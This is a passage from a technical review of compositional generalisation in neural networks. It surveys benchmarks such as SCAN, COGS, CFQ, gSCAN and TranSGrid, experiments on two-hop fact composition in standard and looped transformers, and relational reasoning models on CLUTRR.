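Training presented "turn left" and "jump" alone equally often. But the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the networks were trained to produce it in many settings, while JUMP was the answer to only one command. Marcus's copying network had a similar problem, since its last output digit was 0 in every training example. The best overall network also didn't place "jump" near similar words. Its vectors for "run" and "look" were close (a cosine of 0.73, where 1 means the same direction), but the nearest vector to "jump" had a cosine of only 0.15 with it.

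To test whether the networks lacked evidence that "jump" works like "walk", Lake and Baroni added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining longer "jump" commands was 38.3 per cent after eight different examples and 88.4 per cent after 32. The networks could learn the pattern, but only gradually, whereas a learner with a rule should need very few examples.

The success with "turn left" was also inconsistent. One network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". The symbolic account predicts such inconsistency in a network without structured representations.

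In *Human-like compositional generalization through meta-learning*, Lake describes a similar test for people. Participants studied 14 instructions made of invented words, each paired with a row of coloured circles. One word, "zup", appeared only on its own, like "jump" in SCAN. When participants had to combine it with "fep", which repeats a colour three times, they were right 88 per cent of the time. They scored 76 per cent on instructions that combined several functions. Recurrent networks trained on the same 14 instructions never averaged more than 2.5 per cent. The comparison favours people, because they already knew a language with words like "thrice", while the networks had no earlier training.

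### Questions, sentences and scenes

SCAN covers very little of English, and later benchmarks added more varied language. CFQ, Keysers and colleagues' set of film questions, requires a model to translate each question into a database query. Three types of network scored between 97.4 and 98.5 per cent on a random split, but 14.9 to 18.9 per cent on the splits with the highest compound divergence. One held-out question was "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", where M3 stands for a name. The best network left "female" out of its query.

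Differences in length between training and test examples seem to explain little of this drop. Across many splits, they accounted for 11 to 22 per cent of the variation in accuracy, while compound divergence accounted for 81 to 88 per cent. When Keysers and colleagues divided SCAN in the same way, accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 1 and 6 per cent.

*COGS* covers 21 kinds of new combination. The networks it tested scored 96 to 99 per cent on ordinary test sentences and 16 to 35 per cent on the new combinations, with large differences between runs that differed only in their random seed. Most of the successes came from familiar words in new positions, such as "hedgehog" as an object. New sentence structures were much harder. Accuracy was close to zero on sentences such as "The cake on the table burned", where a type of phrase that described only objects in training describes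 the subject. After training on clauses nested at most two deep, the networks also failed on clauses nested three to five deep, which people can follow.

The PCFG SET task, from Hupkes and colleagues, uses operations on strings. For example, "repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C, and "swap" exchanges the first and last letters. One of its tests withholds certain pairs of operations from training, such as "swap" applied to the result of "repeat", which in this example gives C B C A B A. All three types of network tested did worse on the withheld pairs than on ordinary items.

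*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) introduced gSCAN, in which the correct actions depend on both a command and a scene. In one split, the training targets include other red shapes and squares of other colours, but never red squares. The original network did far worse on red squares than on ordinary items.

### How the scores rose

Later methods have surpassed these results. By 2020, a network that treats verbs as interchangeable by design had solved SCAN's "jump" split, though *COGS* notes that the length split had seen little progress. Other researchers raised SCAN scores by using convolutional networks, training on artificially recombined examples, or processing word order separately from word meaning. Meta-learning later succeeded on the withheld words in both SCAN and COGS, and least-to-most prompting, in which a language model breaks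 a problem into simpler ones, succeeded on SCAN's long commands.

CFQ remained difficult for specialised architectures for longer. According to *-CFQ* (2020), networks built for compositional generalisation also became less accurate as compound divergence increased. On gSCAN, by contrast, a general-purpose transformer outperformed the specialised models. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, used attention to connect the words to the scene, and the model did well on most of the splits. It needed a surprising amount of data for such a narrow set of commands, and many of its remaining errors had more to do with the language than with the scene.

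Several of these methods build in an assumption that the original networks lacked. For example, a network designed to treat verbs as interchangeable has to process "jump" like "walk". Its success shows that this assumption is enough for SCAN, but not that a network would learn it from the training data.

### More variety or more data

In *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, Berlot-Attwell, Carrell and colleagues tested whether ordinary training could supply such an assumption. Their test, CLEVR-HOPE, uses questions about computer-drawn scenes, such as whether there are any rubber cylinders. For each of 29 pairs of attributes, they removed the pair from both the pictures and the questions in training, then compared accuracy on withheld and familiar pairs.

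For LXMERT, a transformer, the gap settled at 5 to 6 percentage points as the training set grew to 560,000 examples. The gap was smaller when more combinations of the same kind were possible. With six possible combinations, such as those of two materials and three shapes, it settled at 7 to 14 points. With 16 or more, such as the 24 combinations of eight colours and three shapes, it was usually close to zero, even though the training set contained fewer examples of each combination.

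Variety may not be the only explanation, because the pairs with 16 or more combinations in this data set are exactly the pairs that include a colour, and colours may be easier to recombine. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge that variety is tied to the type of attribute, but they point out that the gap also followed variety among the pairs without colours. Results on SCAN offer some independent support for the effect of variety. Lake and Baroni increased the number of different "jump" commands while keeping them at about 10 per cent of the training presentations, so the rise to 88.4 per cent came from variety rather than extra practice.

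More data did not help in *COGITAO* either (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2025). This benchmark gives a network a grid of objects and a list of transformations, such as "move up, then rotate", and the network has to produce the resulting grid. Four small networks scored between 16.5 and 81 per cent on pairs of transformations from their training, but at most 0.1 per cent on new pairs, even though one of them reuses the same layers over several steps, which should suit the task. Sometimes a network carried out a familiar transformation instead of the one on the list.

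### TranSGrid: finding the combination

SCAN and COGITAO tell the network which operations to combine. In TranSGrid, from Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, the network has to work this out for itself. It sees two six-by-six boards of digits and must find actions that turn the first board into the second. Any sequence that works counts as correct. There are ten types of action:

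- shift a row left or right, with the end digit wrapping round;
- shift a column up or down in the same way;
- swap a row with the one above or below it;
- swap a column with the one to its left or right;
- rotate a two-by-two block clockwise or anticlockwise.

These actions interfere with one another. Suppose the top row is 1 2 3 4 5 6. Shifting it left gives 2 3 4 5 6 1, and swapping the first two columns gives 3 2 4 5 6 1. Shifting the row back gives 1 3 2 4 5 6, and swapping the columns again gives 3 1 2 4 5 6. The second swap also restores all the other rows, so the four actions together move only three digits. Four random actions change about 19 cells on average.

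Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers, with about 1 million to 88 million weights, on 30 million random sequences of one to nine actions. They tested the models on 4,800 new random sequences and 4,800 constructed ones, all one to twelve actions long. Most of the constructed sequences contained up to three combinations of partly cancelling actions like the one above. The table gives the percentage of sequences that the largest model solved with a single answer and with eight answers, where one correct answer was enough.

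| Test items | One answer | Eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out items | 79.6 | 80.2 |
| Constructed items, all | 55.3 | 61.6 |
| Constructed, 1–4 actions | 95.9 | 98.4 |
| Constructed, 5–8 actions | 54.3 | 65.2 |
| Constructed, 9–12 actions (hardest) | 15.8 | 21.3 |
| Variant with actions kept apart | 78.4 | 79.9 |
| Variant with all but the last action given | 65.3 | 78.4 |

Three quarters of the hardest items are longer than anything in training, so length partly explains the 15.8 per cent. The items with five to eight actions are better evidence, because the model had trained on sequences of those lengths and still solved only about half.

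In the first variant, Qi and colleagues made the actions affect separate parts of the board, but only in items with up to nine actions. It follows from their figures that the model solved at least 97 per cent of these shorter items, compared with at most 74 per cent before the change. Interference between actions therefore seems to account for nearly all its failures at familiar lengths. In the second variant, they supplied every action except the last. This nearly closed the gap when the model could give eight answers, but not when it could give one.

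The variants resemble the older benchmarks. In SCAN, COGS and PCFG SET, the input specifies what to combine, and the parts of a SCAN command hardly affect one another. A two-hop question also specifies what to combine, since "the birthplace of the mother of Ann" names both relations in order. A high score on such tests therefore shows that a network can carry out a combination it is given, but not that it can find one. The early failures are still just as informative, because carrying out "jump twice" is easier than finding a combination.

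TranSGrid may also measure more than systematicity. Each step allows 86 different changes to the board, so there are about 4.7 billion sequences of five actions. Even a program with perfect knowledge of every action would have to search through them, and running out of time would hardly show that it was unsystematic. The training set also did not deliberately withhold any combination. Because its sequences were random, the models would rarely have seen two nearly identical boards separated by many actions, so some failures may come from unfamiliar boards. Keeping the actions apart removes this difficulty as well as the interference.

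### What a held-out score can leave open

SCAN illustrates Ejaz and Bareinboim's point that training data alone do not determine the right answer. A learner that has seen "jump" only on its own can't tell whether it works like "walk", which can be followed by "left", or like "turn left", which can't. "Jump twice" has the same answer either way, but it is still an unfair test by Geiger and colleagues' strict standard, because training never applies "twice" to JUMP. People nonetheless solved the equivalent item with "zup". Failure on the "jump" split therefore shows that a network lacks an assumption that people bring to the task, but doesn't necessarily show that it drew a bad conclusion from its evidence.

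A model may also pass a test by copying. Lake and Baroni warned that a special copying mechanism might solve SCAN without helping on other problems. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) similarly argues that the COGS items that put familiar words in new positions require only filling in a fixed template. A model that has learned the formula for "The baby liked the cake" can replace "cake" with "hedgehog". Of the 21 kinds of item in COGS, 18 are of this type, so a model could score 86 per cent without handling any new sentence structures.

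The answer format can also make scores too low. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of COGS's logical formulas that strongly affect accuracy, so a model may fail because of the notation rather than because it misinterpreted the sentence.

Test examples in a model's pretraining text can also inflate its score, though not for the original SCAN networks or the TranSGrid models, which researchers trained from scratch.

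### Asking for the rule itself

Xu and colleagues, who ask a model for a program instead of withholding combinations, score the program by the size of the table it would need. Their mapping has 16 examples, each pairing a four-letter string with a four-by-four grid. A program that lists every example needs 16 × (4 + 16) = 320 entries. One that has found the rule links each of the eight possible letters to its four cells, which takes 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. If L is the number of entries, plus 20 for each example the program gets wrong, then

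score = 100 × (320 − L) / 280,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100. For example, a 40-entry program with one error scores 93.

Even the order of the rows affected the scores. When each letter controlled one row but the rows no longer followed the order of the letters, o3-mini's score fell from 96 to 73. Poor programming ability does not seem to explain the low scores, because the four models that Xu and colleagues checked wrote correct programs at least 98 per cent of the time when the rule was described in words.

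Xu and colleagues also gave these four models an ordinary held-out test, with eight examples in the prompt and questions about new strings. When each letter controlled the matching row, DeepSeek-V3.2 (in reasoning mode) and Qwen-Max both answered every question correctly, but their programs scored only 65 and 47. Test accuracy and program scores did not correlate significantly across the models and layouts. Asking for the rule therefore can't replace a held-out test. People follow many grammar rules that they couldn't write down, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is about how a mind forms its thoughts, not whether it can describe the process.

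## Experiments on joining two separately learned facts

To answer "What is the birthplace of the mother of Ann?", a network has to recall two facts from its weights, who Ann's mother is and where she was born, and join them. SCAN does not require this recall because each command contains everything the network needs to work out the actions.

Geoffrey Hinton first tested a network on held-out relational facts in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986). He used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. The network received a person and one of 12 relations, such as father or aunt, and had to name the relative. Hinton trained it on 100 of the 104 facts and tested it on the other four. Across two runs from different starting weights, it got seven of the eight test answers right. The 24 people shared six hidden units, which came to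 represent features such as a person's generation and branch of the family. The test was small, and it was fairly easy because a missing fact usually followed from several others and had a counterpart in the other tree. Each question also named only one relation, so the test didn't show whether the network could combine two.

### Facts that appear only on their own

Wang and colleagues designed the experiment that most later studies build on. They generated a random graph of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, in which each entity has 20 facts, and trained a transformer on all 40,000 facts. They also trained it on two-hop questions built from only 95 per cent of the facts. The in-distribution (ID) test uses new pairings of the facts in that 95 per cent. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test joins two of the remaining 2,000 facts, which the network has seen only as single facts. In the family example,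 the network would learn that the birthplace of Beth is York, but would never need this fact to answer a two-hop question during training.

This test includes almost no new pairings of relations, because the 200 relations can be paired in 40,000 ways and the main training set has 273,600 two-hop examples, or about seven per pairing on average. The test is fair by Geiger and colleagues' strict standard, because training includes every fact.

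The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 updates, when its accuracy on the ID test was still below 10 per cent. That accuracy became almost perfect only after about 50 times as much training, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Accuracy on the OOD test was still zero after 2 million updates.

The network generalised sooner on the in-distribution (ID) test when it was trained on more two-hop examples per fact. With 18 per fact, it reached 96.7 per cent accuracy before it had finished fitting the training data, but that training set contains about 95 per cent of all possible pairings. Using a larger graph with the same number of examples per fact made no difference. Neither more examples per fact nor a larger graph helped on the out-of-distribution (OOD) test.

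### Why the network needs each fact twice

To find out how the network answers, Wang and colleagues used two methods. The logit lens converts an internal vector into a prediction, as if it came from the last layer. Causal tracing replaces an internal vector with one from a slightly different question and checks whether the answer changes. Applied to the family example, the steps they found in their eight-layer network are roughly these:

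1. The lower layers retrieve Beth from "Ann" and "mother of", and hold her at the position of "mother of".
2. The network carries "birthplace of" up to layer 5 without using it.
3. The upper layers combine Beth with "birthplace of" and retrieve York.

An ordinary program can look up both facts in the same table, but a standard transformer has separate weights in each layer, so it needs a second copy of Beth's birthplace in its upper layers. Training favours storing that copy only if some two-hop example uses the fact as its second step. On the OOD questions, the network still found the right bridge, which suggests that it failed because its upper layers had no copy of the second fact.

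The need for two copies also helps to explain grokking. To memorise everything, the network must store 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, 313,600 items in total. To compose, it needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. The network learns to memorise faster, but training with a penalty on large weights gradually shifts it towards composing, which requires storing fewer items. Wang and colleagues confirmed that a stronger penalty speeds up grokking, whereas it hurt generalisation in Cheng and Lippl's model.

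Results on a second task support this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network to compare two entities, for example by age. This also requires two facts, but neither depends on the other, so the network can retrieve both at once in its lower layers and needs only one copy of each. On this task, the network did learn to compare entities using facts that it had seen only on their own.

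### Unseen first steps and unseen second steps

If the upper layers lack the second fact, a first fact that never appeared in two-hop training questions should cause less trouble than a second fact that never did. Wang and colleagues' out-of-distribution (OOD) questions couldn't test this, because neither fact had appeared in two-hop training questions. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested the two steps separately.

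| First fact in training | Second fact in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alone and in two-hop questions | Alone and in two-hop questions | Learned after memorisation |
| Alone only | Alone and in two-hop questions | Learned later still |
| Alone and in two-hop questions | Alone only | Not learned |
| Alone only | Alone only | Not learned |

In a further experiment, certain facts appeared in the first step of training questions but never in the second. The network then failed on new questions that needed these facts in the second step, but did no worse on other questions. Practice with a fact in the first step thus did not carry over to the second. The network also learned to use facts in the second step earlier when they appeared there more often.

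The symbolic account predicts this kind of gap for a network without structured representations, but the network does have some reusable parts. Ye and colleagues took the internal vector for the bridge from one question and inserted it into another. In the family example, this would mean putting the vector for Ann's mother into a question about the birthplace of Beth's father. The network would often answer York instead of Bath.

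However, the network could find the bridge without using it to answer the question. The logit lens recovered the right bridge for 81 per cent of questions with an unfamiliar first fact before the network could answer such questions.

### Using the same layers twice

If the problem is that the second step has its own weights, sharing weights between the two steps should help. Wang and colleagues tried this by giving the upper four layers the same weights as the lower four. The network then began to answer out-of-distribution (OOD) questions, though much later in training than in-distribution (ID) ones.

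Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, studied this idea in looped transformers, which pass their vectors through the same stack of layers several times. With one pass, their four-layer model was an ordinary transformer and failed on out-of-distribution (OOD) questions. With two passes, it learned to answer them after about 7,000 epochs (rounds through the training data), and with four passes after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer never succeeded, although it does as much computation as the two-pass model, so the extra computation doesn't explain the result.

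Models that share weights across layers can still fail to combine new facts. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 2,000 new facts about familiar entities to shared-layer models that had already learned to compose facts. The models could use a new fact as the first step of a two-hop question almost at once. When they needed a new fact for the second step, they found the right bridge entity but gave the wrong answer. They learned to answer such questions only after another long period of training or with many more two-hop examples that used the new facts. Because both steps use the same weights, the failure can't be due to the new facts being stored only where the first step can use them.

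He and colleagues also found that late success does not always indicate composition. In one experiment, they added training questions that used every OOD fact as a second step. Accuracy on the OOD test rose late, as in grokking, but the bridge no longer appeared in the middle layers. These models later failed to combine new facts with old ones.

### The bridge in the wrong form

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, offer an explanation for such failures. They used two graphs with 500 entities each. The graphs share 50 relations but no entities, and every entity has 10 outgoing edges, each of which is a fact. They trained the network on all 10,000 facts from both graphs and on 10,000 two-hop questions about the first graph. The OOD test used two-hop questions about the second graph, whose entities had never served as bridges in training.

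A plain looped transformer with two passes scored 71.1 per cent on the ID test and 8.3 per cent on the OOD test. After the first pass, it gave the correct bridge a probability of nearly 1 in both tests. But the vector that held the bridge had a cosine similarity to the bridge's embedding of only 0.33 in the ID test and 0.27 in the OOD test. The layers had learned to look up facts about the bridge from its embedding, but in the second pass they received this rather different vector.

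To test this explanation, Fu and colleagues changed that vector between the two passes without retraining the network. The new vector was

(1 − α) × old vector + α × embedding of the predicted bridge.

With α = 0.1, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rose from 8.3 to 25.9 per cent. With α at about 0.5, both in-distribution (ID) and OOD accuracy were close to 100 per cent. This is good evidence that the network already had both facts and the ability to join them, and that the form of the bridge limited its accuracy.

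DiscoLoop builds this correction into the model. Between passes, it turns each position's vector into a probability for every token, averages the token embeddings using those probabilities as weights, and adds the result to the vector. Fu and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy on both tests. On three-step questions, DiscoLoop got about 65 per cent of the OOD items right, while the plain looped model stayed near zero.

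The identity bridge addresses the same mismatch by changing the training data. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, point out that ordinary two-hop training never requires a network to treat an entity as the same thing when it is an output as when it is an input. Phillips and Halford's network had a similar problem because it used separate input and output weights for each string. Lin, Chen and Xu therefore add "zero-hop" examples, in which both the input and the correct output are Beth. In their simplified task, this let transformers answer two-hop questions without any two-hop examples in training.

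It is less clear whether these networks take two steps. The task had between one and nine relations for the first step and only one for the second, and accuracy fell as the number of relations grew. Venuto and Venuto (2026) report in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* that Lin, Chen and Xu attribute the success to a direct shortcut from the first entity to the answer. Venuto and Venuto adapted the method to a graph in which any of 20 relations could occur at either step. Without two-hop examples, the network scored zero on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution questions. They did not reproduce the original experiment exactly, but their result suggests that the identity bridge alone does not teach composition in a richer task.

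### Putting single facts where the second step happens

Venuto and Venuto's own remedy also changes only the training data, and it works in a standard transformer without loops. In the question "Ann, mother of, birthplace of", the relation "birthplace of" comes third, but in the separately learned fact "Beth, birthplace of" it comes second. They therefore present each fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front. This moves "birthplace of" to third place and Beth to second place, where the network computes the bridge. The padded facts add no new information or two-hop questions to the training data.

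The network later answered all the out-of-distribution questions on a graph of 200 entities and 20 relations. Three further experiments each removed one part of the method.

| Padded facts used in two-hop training | Padded facts seen only alone | Two-hop examples | OOD result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | Yes | Complete success |
| None | All | Yes | Failure |
| All | Some | Yes | Partial success |
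| All | All | No | Failure, also on ID questions |

The second row is the most informative because it shows that putting the unfamiliar facts in the right position did not help unless the familiar facts appeared in the same format. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the network learns to use the familiar facts in two-hop questions, and that the shared format leads it to process the unfamiliar ones in the same way. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from test scores, not from measurements of the network's layers.

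The results were weaker on a graph of the size that Wang and colleagues used. OOD accuracy began to rise later and did not reach 100 per cent by the end of training. When only some of the unfamiliar facts were padded, the network did not generalise to them at all. The method also relies on knowing exactly where in a question the second step happens, which is rarely possible in ordinary text. Still, the success on the small graph shows that a standard transformer can store facts where the second step can use them, if the training data favour this.

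### Baton and the effect of predicting every word

Most of these experiments trained the network to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) examined whether this difference matters. They used the same world as Fu and colleagues, with two graphs of 500 entities, 50 shared relations and 10 edges per entity. They wrote its facts as short sentences, such as "Ann's mother is Beth" and "Ann's mother's birthplace is York".

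Zhang and Chen first tested a plain looped transformer, an eight-layer standard transformer and DiscoLoop. None got more than 1.2 per cent of the out-of-distribution questions right, whether it trained on the answers only or on every token. They then built a family of looped transformers called Baton. Each position in the sentence has an extra slot, and between the two passes the model writes its prediction into the slot as a token embedding. In the second pass, the answer position can read the slots of earlier positions, including the one that holds the bridge, the entity that links the two facts.

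They propose three conditions that help a model to generalise to OOD questions:

- Both steps use the computation that answers single-fact questions.
- The bridge enters the second step as its token embedding.
- The answer position can't read an answer that the model already worked out in the first pass.

The last condition prevents the second pass from copying an answer that the first pass has memorised. If the second pass copied the answer, that training example would no longer train the model to look up the second fact.

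The three versions of Baton differ in where they compute the bridge. Baton-H computes it in the vectors that also predict the next word, while Baton-Q and Baton-Q₀ compute it in separate vectors that are not themselves used to predict a word. However, Baton-Q places the slots so that the model can copy the answers to single-fact questions, which violates the last condition. The table gives average OOD accuracy in per cent at its peak and at the end of training.

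| Model | Answer only: peak | Answer only: end | Every token: peak | Every token: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Baton-Q | 85 | 29 | 69 | 12 |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99 | 99 | 78 | 49 |

Zhang and Chen partly derived the conditions from these failures, so the table alone is weak support for them. Experiments that changed one condition at a time are better evidence. When the researchers hid the slot that let Baton-Q copy its answers, its final accuracy after answer-only training rose from 29 to 80 per cent. They also predicted that Baton-Q₀ would fail if its slots held the model's internal vector for the bridge instead of the embedding. Its accuracy fell from 99 to 2 per cent, although it still identified the right bridge at least 99.9 per cent of the time. This result agrees with Fu and colleagues' explanation. However, with another common way of encoding word positions,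 accuracy also declined during answer-only training, and the conditions do not explain why.

Baton-H is an example of how training on every token can interfere with joining two facts. After "Ann's mother's", it has to predict "birthplace" at the position where it would otherwise compute Beth. When Zhang and Chen removed this prediction from Baton-H's training, its peak accuracy rose from 0 to 93 per cent, but its accuracy then fell to 6 per cent by the end of training.

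Baton-Q₀ avoids this conflict but still loses much of its ability when it trains on every token. During the decline, it still answered every single-fact question correctly and usually found the right bridge, so the fault was in the second step. One possible cause is that many of the words it must predict are arbitrary. After "Ann's mother's", any of Beth's ten relations could follow, but the training set contains only some of them, so the model can reduce its loss by memorising which ones. Zhang and Chen tested this by replacing the actual next word with equal probabilities for all ten relations, and by making similar changes at the other unpredictable positions. Peak accuracy rose from 78 to 93 per cent, but accuracy still fell to 58 per cent by the end. The decline disappeared when the model also no longer had to predict the second relation, although removing that prediction with ordinary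 targets raised final accuracy only from 49 to 61 per cent. How these predictions damage the second step is still unknown.

Baton's design resembles a short program that calls one lookup procedure twice and passes the first result to the second call, so it can be interpreted as symbolic in the same way as the ESBN. Unlike a program, Baton has to learn the lookup, and under some kinds of training it loses the ability to use the lookup for the second step.

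### Why results on looped models differ

DiscoLoop was nearly perfect on both ID and OOD questions in Fu and colleagues' experiments, but when Zhang and Chen trained it on the same kind of data, it scored 11 per cent on ID questions and zero on OOD ones. It never generalised to OOD questions in their 32 runs across different settings. It memorised the two-hop answers in the first pass and copied them in the second. When Zhang and Chen switched off its feedback at the answer position only, OOD accuracy rose to 97 per cent in one run and 100 per cent in another. Fu and colleagues do not report the model size or all the training settings for this task, so it is unclear what prevented copying in their runs.

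Plain looped models also succeed in some studies and fail in others. One likely reason is that the studies used different numbers of two-hop examples in training. The table gives the ratio of this number to the number of facts that could appear in those examples.

| Model | Two-hop examples per fact | Facts seen only alone | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, shared halves | 12.6 | 5% of one graph | Rises late |
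| Kohli and colleagues, looped | 7.2 | 5% of one graph | Rises late |
| Zhang and Chen, looped | 4 | A whole second graph | At most 7% |
| Fu and colleagues, looped | 2 | A whole second graph | 8% |
| Zhang and Chen, looped | 2 | A whole second graph | At most 1% |

Models with seven or more examples per fact generalised, and those with four or fewer largely failed to. This may be because more examples make memorising harder and give the model more practice in using a bridge. When Zhang and Chen raised the number of examples per fact from two to four and trained on answers only, their looped model's ID accuracy rose from about 20 to 100 per cent, but its OOD accuracy hardly changed.

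The studies differ in other ways too. When the unfamiliar facts are scattered through one graph, a model might never be trained to use Beth's birthplace as a second step but still be trained to use her father that way, so it learns to use Beth as a bridge. With two separate graphs, it gets no such training for any entity in the second graph. Kohli and colleagues also trained their two-pass model for about 7,000 epochs, on more than ten times as many examples per epoch, while the other two studies stopped at 3,000 epochs. Coverage is an unlikely explanation, because Kohli and colleagues' examples included about 38 per cent of all possible two-hop questions about the familiar facts, and Zhang and Chen's larger set included 40 per cent. None of these studies trains a plain looped model on separate graphs with seven or more examples per fact, which would show whether the number of examples is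 decisive.

### The cost of longer chains

Longer chains can require far more training data. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small standard transformers on facts about 500 people and 20 relations, and on questions of two, three or four steps. The test questions were new, but the facts needed to answer them could also appear in multi-step training questions, so this was an ID test. The table shows the smallest training sets they compared that gave more than 80 per cent accuracy.

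| Steps | Training questions | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Accuracy rose abruptly, from 6 per cent with 1 million four-step questions to 100 per cent with 2 million. It is uncertain exactly how fast the number of questions required grows with the number of steps, because the comparison covered only three lengths and included no fewer than 20,000 two-step questions. On a smaller graph, three steps required 5 times as many questions as two, and four steps required 20 times as many.

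Longer questions required more training data mainly because they have more possible relation sequences (400 for two steps and 160,000 for four), rather than because they chain more facts. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two steps, the network learned four-step questions from the original 20,000. A network that had learned a general rule for applying the next relation would not need to see so many sequences. Teaching shorter questions before longer ones reduced the amount of data needed, but did not stop it from growing with the number of steps.

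A looped model can do better with such a curriculum. Kohli and colleagues trained one on 15,000 questions of each length, adding longer questions only after it had mastered the shorter ones. The model took more than 1.3 million updates to learn questions of up to four steps, but fewer than about 8,000 for each additional step, up to 22 steps. The growth that Yao and colleagues found is therefore not inevitable, although the two studies used different graphs and different models.

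The looped models could also answer questions with more steps than any in their training if they made more passes during the test. One model trained with eight passes on questions of up to 16 steps could answer 24-step questions. Too many passes made the models less confident in the right answer and eventually less accurate. These questions test productivity, and they use only facts from the set that the models had practised joining.

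## Experiments on family and graph relations, with neural and hybrid models

In the two-hop experiments, a network had to store facts such as Beth's birthplace in its weights. Other experiments supply the facts with each question. The people are new every time, so memorising facts about them doesn't help, and the network has to learn rules, such as that a father's sister is an aunt. Several hybrid models score close to 100 per cent on these tests, even on chains of relations much longer than those in their training data. But their designers knew the form of the rules in advance, and scores have been much lower on newer tests that require rules of other forms.

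### CLUTRR: stories about relatives

The best-known test of this kind is *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019). A model reads a short story about a family and has to name a relation that the story doesn't state. In one story, reproduced in *Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories* (2022), Dorothy goes out for ice cream with her brother Michael, who is Donald's father, so the correct answer is that Dorothy is Donald's aunt.

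To make a story, a program generates a family tree, chooses a relation to ask about, and works backwards to find a chain of facts that implies it. Crowd workers wrote more than 6,000 short passages for chains of one to three facts. The program changes the names in these passages and joins them into longer stories.

In a longer example, Brett is Frank's father, Boyd is Frank's brother, and Jim is Boyd's son. The question is how Jim is related to Brett. The chain from Brett to Jim is "son, brother, son", and a model can shorten it by replacing two neighbouring relations with one:

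1. A son's brother is a son, so the chain becomes "son, son".
2. A son's son is a grandson, so Jim is Brett's grandson.

It could also start from the other end. A brother's son is a nephew, and a son's nephew is a grandson. The second rule is less reliable in real life, because the nephew might be the child of the son's brother-in-law.

Sinha and colleagues trained models on chains of up to three or four relations and tested them on chains of up to ten. The training set included every rule for combining two relations but left out a tenth of the longer combinations. New combinations of a familiar length were fairly easy. A graph attention network, which is a graph neural network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour's message, was nearly perfect on held-out chains of three. Its accuracy fell steadily as the chains grew, so CLUTRR mainly tests productivity. Long chains were also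 hard for crowd workers under time pressure, who got only 40 to 50 per cent of chains of four to six relations right. Trained people with unlimited time got every question right.

The graph attention network had an advantage because it received the facts as a graph. On chains of two and three it scored 100 per cent, while the best model given the stories as text scored 67. Most of this gap came from extracting the facts rather than reasoning over them, since the text models roughly matched the graph network when the test stories reused passages from training. However, the graph network's accuracy fell to 24 per cent when Sinha and colleagues added true but unnecessary facts that created a second route between people on the chain. Training on stories with such facts raised it to 98.

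### Ways to combine two relations

Ordinary graph neural networks can represent the steps that long chains require, but they don't reliably learn them. Khalid and Schockaert (2024), in *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks*, suggest that one reason is the order of the steps. Such a network works outwards from one person, so it combines relations from left to right. Combined this way, the chain "father, father, brother, daughter, brother, mother" gives a grandfather, then a great-uncle, then a great-uncle's daughter, a relation that the training data may not contain. Hybrid models can try different orders. If the model leaves the first "father" until last, the other five relations reduce to "aunt", and a father's aunt is a great-aunt.

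Conditional theorem provers (CTPs) start from a possible conclusion. To check whether Jim is Brett's grandson, a learned module might split this goal into two smaller ones, that somebody is Brett's son and that Jim is that person's son. The prover then looks for facts that fit. In ordinary logic, a fact fits only if its relation is the same symbol as the goal's. CTPs instead use soft unification, which scores each match by comparing the vectors of the two relations. The score changes smoothly with the vectors, so ordinary network training can adjust the rules.

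R5 and NCRL are rule miners. Both take one path between two people and merge neighbouring relations until one relation is left. R5 uses a tree search to select which relations to merge, and stores the rules it finds in a memory. NCRL trains a network to do the merging.

*Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers* (2021) introduced a transformer that keeps a vector for every ordered pair of people instead of for every word. To update the vector for Brett and Jim, it combines each possible intermediate person's relation to Brett with Jim's relation to that person, and uses attention to weight the results. After one layer, the vector for Brett and Boyd can represent "son", by way of Frank. After the next, the vector for Brett and Jim can represent "grandson". Inference rules inspired this "triangular" attention, but the model has no explicit rules. The method also requires a lot of computation,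 because 50 people form 125,000 ordered triples.

Khalid and Schockaert's own model, EpiGNN, is a graph neural network that stores a list of probabilities for each person. The list gives the ways in which that person might be related to a starting person, here Brett. Let fᵢ be the probability that Boyd stands in relation i to Brett, and rⱼ the probability that Jim stands in relation j to Boyd. The list for Jim is then

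Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ rⱼ aᵢⱼ,

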